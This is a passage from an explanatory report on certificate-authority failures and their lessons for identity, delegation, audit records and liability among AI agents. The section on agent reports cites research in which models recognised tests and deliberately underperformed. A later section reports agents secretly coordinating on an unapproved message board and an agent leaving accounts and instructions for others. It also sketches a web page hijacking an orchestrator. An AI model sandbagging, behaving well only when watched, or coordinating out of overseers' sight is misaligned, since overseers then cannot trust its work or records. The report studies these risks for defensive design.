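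Whether to rely on a token's expiry or check for revocation depends on the action. An hour-long token is probably safe enough for reading public timetables. A payment justifies a one-time check just before it goes through, like the one in SPKI, and should be refused if no answer comes. Neither method can undo a completed payment, but a bank could hold large transfers for ten minutes before sending them, so that a revocation arriving in that time would still stop the transfer.

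## When an issuer at the top fails

Revocation and short lifetimes depend on an issuer that works properly. If a certificate authority (CA) loses control of its signing, an attacker can get new certificates as fast as anyone can revoke the old ones.

In a compromise, an outsider becomes able to sign certificates in the CA's name. In misissuance, the CA signs a certificate it should not, through error, carelessness or dishonesty. A browser cannot detect either from the certificate alone, because the signature is valid and leads back to a trusted root. Since most CAs can vouch for any website, both failures endanger everyone whose browser trusts the root, including people who have never visited a site that uses that CA.

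### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose customers included lawyers, notaries and government ministries. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how an intruder took it over. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network with the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after its staff repaired a daily check that had stopped working. It revoked the false certificates it could find, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem.

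DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every address under google.com. Attackers used it to intercept connections to Google, mostly in Iran. On 28 August a customer of an Iranian internet provider asked on a Google support forum about a warning in Chrome. The warning appeared because Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs that could issue certificates for Google's sites, a method called pinning, and DigiNotar was not on it. A browser without that check would have shown no warning.

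Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, had checked with DigiNotar whether the false Google certificate was still valid. These checks gave investigators a rough count of the victims.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device that staff activated with smartcards. An intruder who controlled a CA server while its key was active could sign with that key without stealing it. Some servers signed revocation lists automatically, so their keys must have been active at least some of the time.

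Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder had compromised all eight of DigiNotar's certificate authority servers. The logs were generally stored on the same servers, and the intruder had tampered with them. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, some perhaps with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. On 1 September DigiNotar changed its status service to approve only certificates on a list of known good ones. The new check still could not detect a false certificate that shared a genuine one's serial number.

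DigiNotar was also a delegate, because it issued certificates for public services under the Dutch government's root. According to Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), the government's computer emergency team said these certificates came from a separate process that the intruder had not compromised. Mozilla therefore exempted them when it removed DigiNotar from Firefox. Within days the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption. Mozilla had good reason to think the government honest, but the government had vouched for DigiNotar before it knew enough to do so.

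The security company VASCO had bought DigiNotar in January 2011 for $12.9 million, according to the Daily Herald's *VASC0 subsidiary in Netherlands declared bankrupt*. VASCO at first expected the break-in to have a "minimal" impact, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

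### Partners who could order certificates

A CA may have a registration authority (RA), often an outside company, check applicants. The RA confirms that an applicant controls a domain and then asks the CA to sign the certificate. The RA doesn't need a signing key, but if the CA signs whatever the RA requests, an attacker who takes over the RA can get fraudulent certificates without stealing the CA's key.

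Comodo issued false certificates four months before DigiNotar did. On 15 March 2011, according to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), an attacker broke into a partner's account, created a new user and ordered nine certificates for seven domains, including login pages for Yahoo and Skype. An internal check at Comodo exposed the attack almost immediately. Comodo revoked all nine certificates and alerted browser makers, but the attacker had already received at least one. The intruder at DigiNotar later left a signature that investigators had also found after the Comodo attack.

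Comodo's signing system was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, and nobody had broken into it. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) criticises how much Comodo trusted partners whose network security it did not oversee. It also explains that Comodo had signed the certificates directly with its root, so browser makers could not tell them apart from its other certificates and block only that partner's. Mozilla asked Comodo to use a different intermediate certificate for each RA, so that a browser could reject one partner's certificates without affecting the rest.

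Symantec's failures lasted longer. In 2015 it admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, some of them for Google's domains. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more questionable certificates in public certificate logs within a few minutes. According to SecurityWeek, a further investigation found 164 more certificates for 76 domains, and more than 2,400 for unregistered domains.

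On 19 January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, posted about 270 suspicious certificates, issued by several CAs, that he had found in the same kind of logs. Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, one of its outside partners. When asked about four such partners, Symantec admitted that neither it nor its auditor, KPMG, had noticed that some required audits were missing. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) adds that Symantec had known for some time about security weaknesses at organisations it had allowed to issue certificates.

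### Signing power in a customer's hands

An intermediate certificate is more dangerous than an RA account because its holder can sign without asking the CA each time. In August 2011 the Turkish CA TURKTRUST mistakenly gave two customers intermediate certificates instead of ordinary website certificates. *Searching the ICSI Notary for Rogue Turktrust Intermediate Certificates* (Amann, 2013) gives the date as 8 August. More than 16 months later, on 24 December 2012, Chrome blocked a false certificate for Google's domains that had been signed with one of the two intermediates. According to Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013), TURKTRUST discovered its mistake only after Google contacted it.

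TURKTRUST could have contained this accident by signing customers' certificates with an intermediate that had a depth limit of 0, at least in browsers that enforced such limits.

In March 2015 CNNIC, a Chinese certificate authority under the country's internet regulator, deliberately gave another company the power to issue certificates. It issued an intermediate certificate to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company, for a 23-day test. MCS put the private key in a firewall that could inspect encrypted traffic by posing as the websites its users visited. When someone on the MCS network went online, the firewall automatically created certificates for Google's domains and others. Google learned of these certificates on 20 March, according to *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015).

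CNNIC's contract with MCS allowed MCS to issue certificates only for domains it owned or controlled. The certificate CNNIC gave MCS had no such limit, so browsers could not enforce the contract. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) notes that browser rules already required a CA either to limit an intermediate technically or to disclose it and have it audited. CNNIC did neither, although it had confirmed less than a year earlier that all its intermediates met this requirement. MCS said that CNNIC had given it no instructions for storing the key, and that it chose the firewall because it thought that was its most secure system.

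An audit would probably not have exposed the problem. The rules at the time required a CA to review a quarterly sample of one certificate or 3% of those it had issued. A random sample of 3% misses any particular certificate 97% of the time. The test certificate would also have expired before the next audit.

Three of the five failures therefore began with an outside delegate that the CA did not supervise closely. TURKTRUST is a variation, because it did not know it had any such delegates. DigiNotar failed through its own weak security, but the Dutch government was slow to see how this affected the certificates under its own root.

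Outsiders also exposed four of the five. Comodo's own check was the exception, and Comodo was able to limit the damage within hours.

### The power to remove a CA

Browser makers imposed the main penalties. A certificate authority (CA) can keep signing certificates after browser makers stop trusting it, but few website owners will pay for a certificate that causes a warning.

| CA | Main response of browser makers |
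|---|---|
| Comodo | They blocked the nine certificates and kept the root |
| DigiNotar | They removed it completely, some within days |
| TURKTRUST | They blocked both intermediates; Google removed a mark of stricter identity checks, and Mozilla delayed a new root for about five months |
| CNNIC | Google removed its roots but allowed existing certificates for a time; Mozilla refused new ones |
| Symantec | Google removed its old roots in stages, ending in October 2018 |

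The issuer's size affected these decisions. Mozilla considered advising users to stop trusting Comodo, but this might have broken "a significant portion of the legitimate web", and website owners who had done nothing wrong would have had to buy new certificates in a hurry. DigiNotar was small enough to remove at once.

Comodo had also reported the attack straight away, whereas DigiNotar revoked certificates for Mozilla's own site and didn't tell Mozilla for six weeks. A reader commenting on Mozilla's announcement argued that removing Comodo would only teach other CAs to hide their mistakes. This is a good reason to be lenient with a CA that reports promptly, unless it fails repeatedly.

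Symantec was large but had a long record of problems, so its case helps to separate size from good behaviour. Its size delayed the loss of trust but did not prevent it. Google's first proposal would have removed trust in Symantec's older certificates in August 2017, but Google postponed this to April 2018 to give website owners more time. The full removal came in October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's post. Symantec had meanwhile sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

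No legislature or election had given browser makers this power. Another reader objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and suggested that a competent organisation take temporary control of a failed CA instead. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that no CA has a right to a place in Firefox, and that a new manager could not recall the unknown number of false certificates already in use. His second point is convincing for a compromise like DigiNotar's, but weaker for misissuance, where new management may be what a CA needs, as with DigiCert's takeover of Symantec's business.

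Browsers may also still trust certificates from a removed root if another CA has signed a certificate for that root's key, because this gives them a second path to a trusted root. For this reason, Mozilla switched from leaving out DigiNotar's root to marking it as distrusted, as Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) explains. An agent registry that deletes a bad issuer would likewise need to mark it as distrusted if other issuers can vouch for it.

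### Penalties short of removal

After several of these cases, browser makers looked for ways to punish a CA without breaking its customers' websites. One way is to restrict the domain names it may certify. In 2013 Mozilla, like Google, limited the French government's root to .fr and 12 domains for French overseas territories. This works well for a CA that serves a particular territory, but it would have been little use against Symantec, which sold certificates worldwide.

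Browser makers can also distrust only an issuer's new certificates. Mozilla did this with CNNIC, refusing any certificate dated 1 April 2015 or later. Websites with older certificates kept working, but CNNIC could no longer sell useful new ones to sites with Firefox visitors. Mozilla's *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* acknowledges that CNNIC could have backdated new certificates, because it writes the date into each one itself. Mozilla therefore asked for a list of all existing certificates and reserved the right to act if one with an earlier date turned up that was not on the list.

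A cutoff date works for a CA that is careless but still controls its keys. It would have been useless against DigiNotar's intruder, who may have been able to put any date on a false certificate.

Google used a stronger version against Entrust, a large CA, in 2024. It had lost confidence in Entrust after years of rule violations and unkept promises to improve, although nobody had broken into the company. Chrome stopped accepting Entrust certificates that first entered a public log after 11 November 2024. The log supplies this timestamp, so Entrust could not backdate it alone. Older certificates worked until they expired. Entrust soon sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business. In 2025 Google applied the same method in Chrome to Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary, with a cutoff at the end of July.

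The method has made it easier to act against large CAs, because website owners can switch when they next renew. It will work faster as certificate lifetimes fall. With a maximum of 47 days, all of a distrusted CA's old certificates would expire within seven weeks. Agent credentials that last an hour would make removal easier still, if the agents' owners could get replacements from another issuer that quickly.

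### Certificate authorities for agents

Several proposals would give agents their own CAs. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, describe a directory in which an agent can look up another by name and by what it does. An RA checks each new agent, a CA issues its certificate, and the registry stores both the certificate and a description of the agent. A name might look like this:

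```
a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa
```

The name gives the communication protocol, the agent, its ability, its provider and its version. The last part can hold extra information, in this case a reference to a US health privacy law. Huang and colleagues suggest registering most of these names with a body similar to ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names.

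This design has the same division of labour that failed at Comodo and Symantec. An RA with poor security could register a fake agent under a bank's name, and the CA would sign its certificate. The RA's job might also be harder here, because software can test whether somebody controls a domain more easily than it can test whether an agent translates documents well.

The proposal's outline for checking a certificate chain includes checking whether each certificate has been revoked and following the chain up to a trusted CA, but it omits checking whether the certificates in between belong to CAs. A developer who followed only this outline would repeat a mistake in Internet Explorer that let anyone with a valid certificate for one website issue certificates the browser would accept for any other.

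*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a three-level hierarchy. An offline root certifies one or more certificate authorities (CAs) for each organisation, and these CAs issue agent certificates that last an hour by default. Organisations under different roots can exchange lists of the CAs they trust. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that was due to expire on 10 October 2026.

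APKI certificates also contain a trust score from 0 to 100 that falls over time unless the agent's behaviour earns new points. If an agent starts at 75 and loses 5 points an hour, a service that requires at least 60 would reject it after three hours. This might help against an agent that slowly becomes unreliable, but it doesn't protect against a compromised CA, because an intruder who can sign certificates can give each one a score of 100.

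The draft requires issuers to mark the score as non-critical and recommends the same for the agent's permitted actions. This makes the system easier to adopt, but older software can ignore the limits, as it could with name constraints on the web.

*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), an Internet-Draft from September, takes the stricter approach. Each organisation has its own registry with a CA, and software must reject an agent certificate whose limits it cannot interpret. The registry issues a certificate only after the agent's owner and a separate policy authority have both approved the agent, and they must sign with different keys. This would help against a single dishonest employee or stolen key, but an intruder who took over the registry's CA, as at DigiNotar, could still issue certificates without either approval.

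### Who would do the browser makers' job?

All three designs need someone to decide which issuers deserve trust and to remove those that fail. Browser makers could do this because almost every visitor to a website used their software, they could update it quickly, and CAs could not do business without them. Agents have no equivalent yet. An agent may run on one company's model and another's cloud service and call tools from a dozen others.

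A few large platforms, such as cloud providers and the companies behind the leading models, are the nearest match. They could spot suspicious patterns across millions of agents and act within hours. After Chrome detected TURKTRUST's false certificate, Google blocked the first intermediate the next day, Christmas Day, and the second a day later. Platforms also employ people who can judge whether an issuer's explanation makes technical sense.

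A platform that runs agents, issues their certificates and keeps the list of trusted issuers has a conflict of interest. It would have to punish itself if it failed as an issuer, and it could use security as an excuse to shut out a rival. Google faces a milder form of this conflict because it makes a browser and also runs a CA. Competition between browsers helped, because no single company controlled every list, and much of the argument about Symantec took place in public. Agent platforms would need similarly open procedures before outsiders had reason to accept their decisions.

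The best argument for governments is that, unlike any platform, they can demand records, enter offices, impose fines and give a company the right to appeal. In September 2011 the Dutch state put its own operational director in charge of DigiNotar, and the telecommunications regulator ended the company's registration as an issuer of legally recognised signatures. A hospital or a small business that cannot negotiate with a large platform may also get a hearing from a regulator.

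Governments also rely on issuers and sometimes run them. The Dutch government wrongly vouched for the part of DigiNotar that it used itself, and its tax administration was still using some DigiNotar certificates after November 2011, with extra precautions. The French government's certificate authority and CNNIC, China's state-run internet registry, both misissued certificates, so state control did not ensure care. A national list of trusted issuers would need recognition abroad. When Mozilla restricted CNNIC, many Chinese readers thanked it, but one called the decision political and deleted Firefox.

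If each organisation has its own root, nobody needs a global list of trusted issuers. A company trusts its own issuer and those of partners it has chosen, so the failure of an unknown issuer does not affect it. This arrangement protects best against the web's weakest-link problem, and it suits most business between companies, since they already have contracts with one another.

It works less well for strangers. If 100 companies all want to deal with one another directly, they need

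100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

pairwise agreements, while a shared list needs 100 entries. Small companies would probably hire someone to run their roots, and if most of them chose the same few providers, a break-in at one provider could expose thousands of supposedly separate organisations.

Separate roots seem the best default for permissions, because the owner of a resource should usually decide who may use it. An airline can issue the tokens for its own booking system without asking a global authority. A shared list is more useful for establishing identity when an agent meets a company it has never dealt with. Several platforms could keep such lists under public rules, and regulators could investigate both the issuers and the platforms. Because permissions would be issued separately, an error on the identity list would let a false agent pass an identity check but would not by itself give it permission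 to spend money.

### The orchestrator as an issuer

An orchestrating agent acts as a small issuer when it narrows its own permissions and passes them to sub-agents. If an attacker takes it over, every agent below it may receive false instructions along with valid tokens. The sub-agents are unlikely to notice, because their instructions normally come from the orchestrator.

The damage has a limit that a root CA's failure does not. Under attenuation, a hijacked orchestrator cannot pass on more than it holds. How much it holds depends on how many principals it serves. In the flight example, the traveller's personal agent might have one token worth up to €300. If the agency's agent holds similar tokens from 10,000 customers, an attacker who controls it could spend up to

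10,000 × €300 = €3,000,000

The agency's agent sits lower in each chain than the customers' personal agents, but it needs much stronger protection. One way to protect it is to run a separate copy for each customer, with access only to that customer's tokens. Then a web page that hijacks one copy does not expose the others.

Trujillo would forbid orchestrators to issue certificates. To start a new sub-agent, an orchestrator would have to send a request to the registry, which would check it against a list of the agents that orchestrator may start. Trujillo points out that if an agent's certificate allowed it to sign others, it could create sub-agents without this check, even though every signature would be valid. The software must also reject any agent certificate that doesn't state whether its holder is a CA, a rule that would have closed the gap in Internet Explorer 6.

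This limits which agents a hijacked orchestrator can create, but not how it uses the ones it is allowed to start. It also makes the registry the organisation's most valuable target. It is probably still worthwhile, because a registry can run fixed code on a well-guarded machine, while an orchestrator has to read emails and web pages written by strangers.

Other organisations are at risk only as far as they have agreed to accept the orchestrator's agents. In Trujillo's draft, one organisation can sign a grant that lets another start a particular agent. The grant names both organisations and sets the agent's permissions, its lifetime and how many times the other organisation may start it. Suppose the airline lets the agency start a booking agent up to 50 times a day, with permission to reserve seats but not to issue refunds. An attacker who took over the agency's orchestrator could make false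 reservations until the airline withdrew the grant, but could not use the grant to refund tickets or to start agents at a hotel chain that had never dealt with the agency.

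## Public records of who authorised what

If false reservations start arriving under the airline's grant to the agency, the airline can withdraw the grant at once. To decide whether to renew it, the airline has to find out whether somebody hijacked the agency's orchestrator, the orchestrator misread its customers' requests, or the airline's own software was at fault.

Accountability is the ability to establish who authorised an act and who performed it, and to make them answer for it. It requires evidence that outsiders have reason to believe. A company's log of its own systems can help engineers find faults, but it often falls short as evidence because the company can edit it, lose it or write an entry after a complaint arrives. An intruder may be able to do the same, as happened at DigiNotar. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful data, but cannot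 by itself give a third party proof that its operator could not later deny.

A signature shows who made a record, but the signer can still destroy the record, or later sign a different version and backdate it. A transparency log guards against both. It is a public record that people can add to, but nobody can secretly alter or remove its entries. The web has used such logs for certificates for years.

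### How Certificate Transparency works

The break-in at DigiNotar prompted the design of Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). It does not stop a CA from signing a false certificate. It makes certificates public, so that the owner of a name can discover a false one. Several independent organisations run the logs, and a new certificate normally goes through these steps:

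1. The CA sends a near-final version of the certificate to two or more logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
4. The browser checks the timestamps along with the rest of the certificate.
5. The operator adds the certificate to the log and signs a short summary of the log's new contents.
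6. Monitors, which are programs that read every new entry, alert domain owners to certificates for their names.

The summary in step 5 comes from a hash tree. Let H be a hash function for which nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same hash. For a log with eight certificates, c1 to c8, the operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

```
                  root
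              /          \
         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
     h12       h34    h56       h78
    /   \     /   \  /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3  h4  h5  h6   h7   h8
```

Here h3 = H(c3), h34 = H(h3, h4), and so on. Changing any certificate changes every value above it, including the root, which the operator signs.

To prove that c3 is in the log, the operator supplies only h4, h12 and h5678. Anyone who has the certificate can then compute

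h3 = H(c3)
h34 = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root = H(h1234, h5678)

and compare the result with the signed root. The number of values grows very slowly with the size of the log. For a billion certificates the operator has to supply about 30, which at 32 bytes each is less than a kilobyte.

A monitor can use a similar calculation to check that the operator has removed nothing. Suppose the monitor saved the signed root, h1234, when the log had only the first four certificates. Once the log has eight, the operator sends h5678, and the monitor checks that H(h1234, h5678) equals the new root. If the operator had altered or dropped one of the first four, the two values would not match.

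An operator could still keep two different trees and show them to different people. It would then have signed two roots, and anyone who obtained both could expose it because no proof could reconcile them. Monitors therefore have reason to compare the roots they receive, and browsers have reason to require timestamps from more than one log. Browsers usually rely on the signed timestamps and leave others to check the tree, since asking a log for a proof at every visit would take time and reveal to the operator which sites the user was opening.

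### Why certificate authorities log their certificates

CAs rarely used name constraints, and most browsers accepted a certificate when they could not check its revocation status. Logging succeeded where these two measures failed largely because browsers required it. According to Cloudflare, many modern browsers refuse a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs. A CA can still sign a certificate in secret, but it will be of little use against people using those browsers. The website owner would also notice on the first day, because visitors would see an error.

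The logs have exposed serious failures, including test certificates that Symantec issued for domains it had no permission to certify. However, a log only records the evidence, so somebody has to check it.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, offers a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses behind names like example.com. Devices cannot look up the service's own name before they reach it, so they have to connect by number, and its certificate lists that number. An impostor with a false certificate might be able to read people's lookups or send them to the wrong sites.

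Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its issuing system and had entered the addresses incorrectly. It revoked five certificates within about half an hour and four more after roughly three to six weeks. The other three were still valid when someone pointed out the problem on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

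Cloudflare found no evidence that anybody had misused the certificates. Fina said the private keys had never left its control and it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Fewer people were at risk because Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not include Fina in their root stores, though Microsoft did.

Cloudflare's own monitoring missed the certificates, although the company runs logs and sells a service that alerts customers to false certificates. It lists three failures. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that named an IP address. Its alerts were so poorly filtered that legitimate certificates triggered more of them than staff could handle. Because of this noise, it had not turned on alerts for all its domains. Two people then reported the certificates through its programme for security researchers, but staff misjudged both reports. The right team learned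 of the problem from a public mailing list on the morning of 3 September.

Microsoft was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by 06:34 the next morning, less than 20 hours after the message to the mailing list. The evidence had been public all along, but nobody with a reason to object had been reading it. Agents could produce far more records than CAs do, so picking out the ones that matter would probably be even harder.

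Luck also played a part, because Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in most programs that use lookup services like 1.1.1.1. Browsers require logging, but most of those programs do not. Cloudflare says it is working on extending the requirement to other software, and it advises root store operators to make every CA in their stores log its certificates.

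### Separate records from users, agents and services

A certificate log needs one kind of entry, and the entry is a document that the website shows to every visitor anyway. The story of an agent's task is scattered across several companies and much of it is private. In the audit architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, nobody watches the whole chain. The user's software, each agent and each service record their own part, and an auditor joins the records up later. There are four types:

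- Interaction records contain what people and agents told each other, including prompts, approvals and refusals.
- Delegation records state who gave authority to whom, for what and within which limits.
- Authorisation transition records note each change in a permission, such as an approval, a narrowing, a revocation or an expiry.
- Action records describe what happened at the tool or service where an action took effect.

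Every request carries a shared context so that the records can be joined. This context identifies the whole task, the event that led to the request, the current agent and the party it acts for. Software can put it in a web request or inside an access token, next to the nested list of actors.

Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent is untrustworthy, since its behaviour is what the auditor wants to examine. The service's records therefore matter because they describe the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. Parties that need stronger evidence can also use attestation or a transparency log. Attestation provides signed evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when it made a record. Registering the record in a transparency log fixes its content and shows that it existed by a certain time. Neither establishes that the content is true, because a correctly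 configured agent can still record a wrong reason for what it did, and the log would preserve that error.

Under the proposal, the audit store should preferably be independent of the agent it records. Alternatively, each agent can run its own store and send copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with. This needs no outside company, and changing a record later is risky because the other agent has a copy. Two companies that wanted to hide something could still agree to change both copies.

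### Finding the link at fault

In the flight example, the records that matter most might look like this:

| Record | Kept by | Follows from | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | Traveller's app | | Traveller asks for "a cheap flight to Rome on Friday that I can cancel" |
| int-2 | Personal agent | int-1 | Asks the agency's agent for "a low-cost flight to Rome on Friday" |
| int-3 | Agency's agent | int-2 | Asks the airline's agent for "a seat to Rome on Friday" |
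| act-4 | Airline's booking system | int-3 | Business class, non-cancellable, €1,400 |

The auditor starts with the ticket and works back up the chain of agents. The airline's agent booked what it was asked for, although it could have checked before choosing business class. The agency's agent had dropped the words about price, and the personal agent had already left out the condition about cancelling. So two companies are each to blame for a different part of the loss, and the traveller knows which to approach about each part, though whether either has to pay is a legal question.

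Delegation records alone would not have revealed this, because the permissions narrowed at each delegation, as they should. An audit system that leaves out the messages to save space or protect privacy will miss the kind of fault the traveller is complaining about.

The companies' records may also contradict each other. Suppose the personal agent's provider has a copy of int-2 that includes "that I can cancel", but the agency's copy does not. If the personal agent signs its requests, the agency can settle the matter by showing the signed message it received. If the provider registered int-2 in a transparency log at 14:01, before anyone complained, the log shows that the record was not rewritten later, though it could already have been false when it was registered.

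All of this happens after the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal does not cover using records to stop an action in progress, so the traveller would still have ended up with the wrong ticket.

### From a refused request to a meeting in San Francisco

Records from different companies can only be joined up if they use compatible formats, which somebody has to define. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a meeting aimed at forming a working group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft backed the request, which gave an estimated attendance of 100. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason.

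The meeting on the subject took place four months later at IETF 127 in San Francisco, which ran from 14 to 20 November. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. The IETF agenda set aside 90 minutes and ruled out presentations of particular technical solutions. Speakers were to cover three uses, including one for ordinary users and one for companies that set up cloud services. A third of the time went to open discussion of what a working group should do, and the chairs were to put questions to the room at the end. It is not yet known whether the session won enough support for a working group.

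Even with a working group, usable standards would take time to develop. Kühlewind and Birkholz list three pieces of possible future work: formats for each type of record, rules for passing on the shared context, and a way for auditors to search the records. The field names in their examples are placeholders.

### Reports on the agent one hired

A chain of agents can produce some evidence even if the parties do not use common formats for all their records. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent sign reports on the agent it hired. In the flight example, the agency's agent would report to the personal agent on the airline's agent, and the personal agent would report to the traveller on the agency's agent. Each party deals only with its neighbours, as companies usually do with suppliers and subcontractors, so the traveller does not need access to the airline's records and the airline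 does not need to know who the traveller's provider is.

The signature proves who made a report and stops that party from denying it later. It adds nothing to the reporter's judgement. Suppose a delegate does 2% of its jobs badly, and the reporting agent notices half of the bad jobs but also condemns 1% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 jobs:

| | Good report | Bad report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
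| Job done well | 9,702 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Job done badly | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A good report lowers the chance that the job went badly from 2% to about 1%. Almost half of the bad reports are unfair. If the two agents share a model and its blind spots, the reporter may notice far fewer than half of the bad jobs.

The reporter may also have reasons to report favourably. It chose the delegate, so a bad report reflects badly on that choice. In this example, the agency may also earn a commission on the expensive ticket. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for another has different interests and may hold back information. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents have no such hidden agenda, but they expect this to change when agents work for many different people and firms. They also cite research in which models recognised that they were being tested,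 and other research in which models deliberately underperformed. A delegate might therefore behave well only on jobs it expects its delegator to inspect.

Reports would be more useful if they contained facts instead of verdicts such as "The airline's agent performed well", which are hard to disprove. If the agency's agent signs a report that the ticket costs €180 and is refundable, the traveller can compare this with the ticket, and a false report becomes evidence against the agency. This works for bookings and payments, but less well for tasks that are hard to check, such as open-ended research. For such tasks, a principal could have an outside reviewer repeat a small random sample, so that an agent that reports too favourably on its delegates might be caught.

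### Delegation that leaves no record

A hash tree can prove that nobody has removed entries from a log, but not that everyone added the entries they should have. Browsers addressed this problem for certificates by rejecting those without timestamps from a log. The problem is harder for agents because one agent can get another to do something without using any credential that a service could reject.

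Some gaps have ordinary technical causes. Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying to the proposal for a working group, asked for guidance on chains in which some links use website cookies, API keys or a company's own login system instead of OAuth. A token's list of actors may stop at such a link even if everyone involved is honest. Small gaps also add up. If each of four parties has a usable record 95% of the time, and the gaps are independent, the auditor gets a complete trail in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴).

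Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge other gaps that they deliberately left in their architecture, which does not deal with a dishonest service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude.

Agents may also coordinate in ways that none of their operators intended. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been coordinating on a message board that nobody had approved. Records of authorised delegation would presumably have shown these agents working separately, because none had formally delegated anything to another. Such records would also have missed the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that left its accounts and instructions for others to find.

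Service records would still reveal some delegation that happens outside recorded channels. Suppose one agent posts a request on a message board, and another carries it out with its own valid permission. The service records the action under the names of the second agent and its principal, so an auditor could search for actions that do not follow from anything the principal asked for. This might expose crude cases, but the second agent could tie the action to a genuine request, and a language model can easily invent a plausible connection. Operators would do better to restrict and monitor the agents' network access, so that agents have to message each other through recorded channels. This would make the agents somewhat less useful, since they often need the open internet for their work.

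### Who may see the whole chain

More complete records reveal more about people. Flanagan accepts that knowing which parties were involved, and what authority they had, would help settle who bears the consequences when an agent overspends or buys the wrong thing. But she points out that records of agents' work can expose more than a browsing history. They may show what a person was trying to achieve, under what constraints, and which decisions they were willing to hand over.

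The shared context leaks information even without the messages. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that an outside company can see from it that a larger task exists, roughly how big it is, who took part earlier, and how the work was divided. They add that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance. For example, an airline could learn that a customer's agent had also asked three competitors, and raise its price.

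Their replies to the objection involve showing each party less:

- The public log can hold only a hash of a record, while the record itself stays in a store with restricted access.
- Software can encrypt the identifier that links the records, so that only a chosen auditor can read it.
- A user can have a different identifier at each service, so that two services cannot easily match their data.
- When a request leaves a company, the company can replace the earlier part of the chain with a meaningless code, and keep the key to the code itself.

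These measures seem enough to answer the claim that accountability requires everyone to see everything. But an outsider could guess a short message such as "a seat to Rome on Friday", hash the guess and look for a match, so the software should add a long random value to the message before hashing it. Even then, the entry reveals that something happened at a certain time, as Kühlewind and Birkholz concede.

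Hiding the chain also gives power to whoever can reveal it. If the agency replaces the traveller's part of the chain with a code, the airline has to ask the agency who was behind a suspicious booking. The agency may refuse, or may have gone out of business. Encrypting the names so that an independent auditor can decrypt them means the airline doesn't have to rely on the agency, but the companies have to agree in advance on the auditor and on when the airline or the traveller can have the names decrypted.

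## Who pays when a subdelegated agent causes harm

Even if an auditor can establish which agent dropped which condition from the traveller's request, the traveller can get their money back only if somebody is liable, meaning legally required to compensate them.

Liability does not always fall on whoever caused the harm. If an employee injures someone by driving carelessly on a delivery, the employer usually has to pay. A new shop may put the one next door out of business by competing with it and owe it nothing. In the flight example, the airline's agent helped to cause the loss, but the airline may owe nothing because it sold a ticket that matched the request it received.

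To compare the possible rules, suppose the traveller's plans change and the airline refuses to refund the €1,400 ticket. The unexpected payment has also overdrawn the traveller's bank account, adding €200 in charges. The total loss is €1,600.

### A root CA answers for its intermediates

The certificate industry holds a certificate authority (CA) responsible for work it delegates. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a root CA is responsible for an intermediate CA's performance and liabilities "as if the Root CA were the Subordinate CA issuing the Certificates", even if the intermediate is an independent company. When an outside partner carries out tasks for a CA, the two may agree who bears which cost, but the CA remains as responsible for meeting the requirements as if it had done the work itself.

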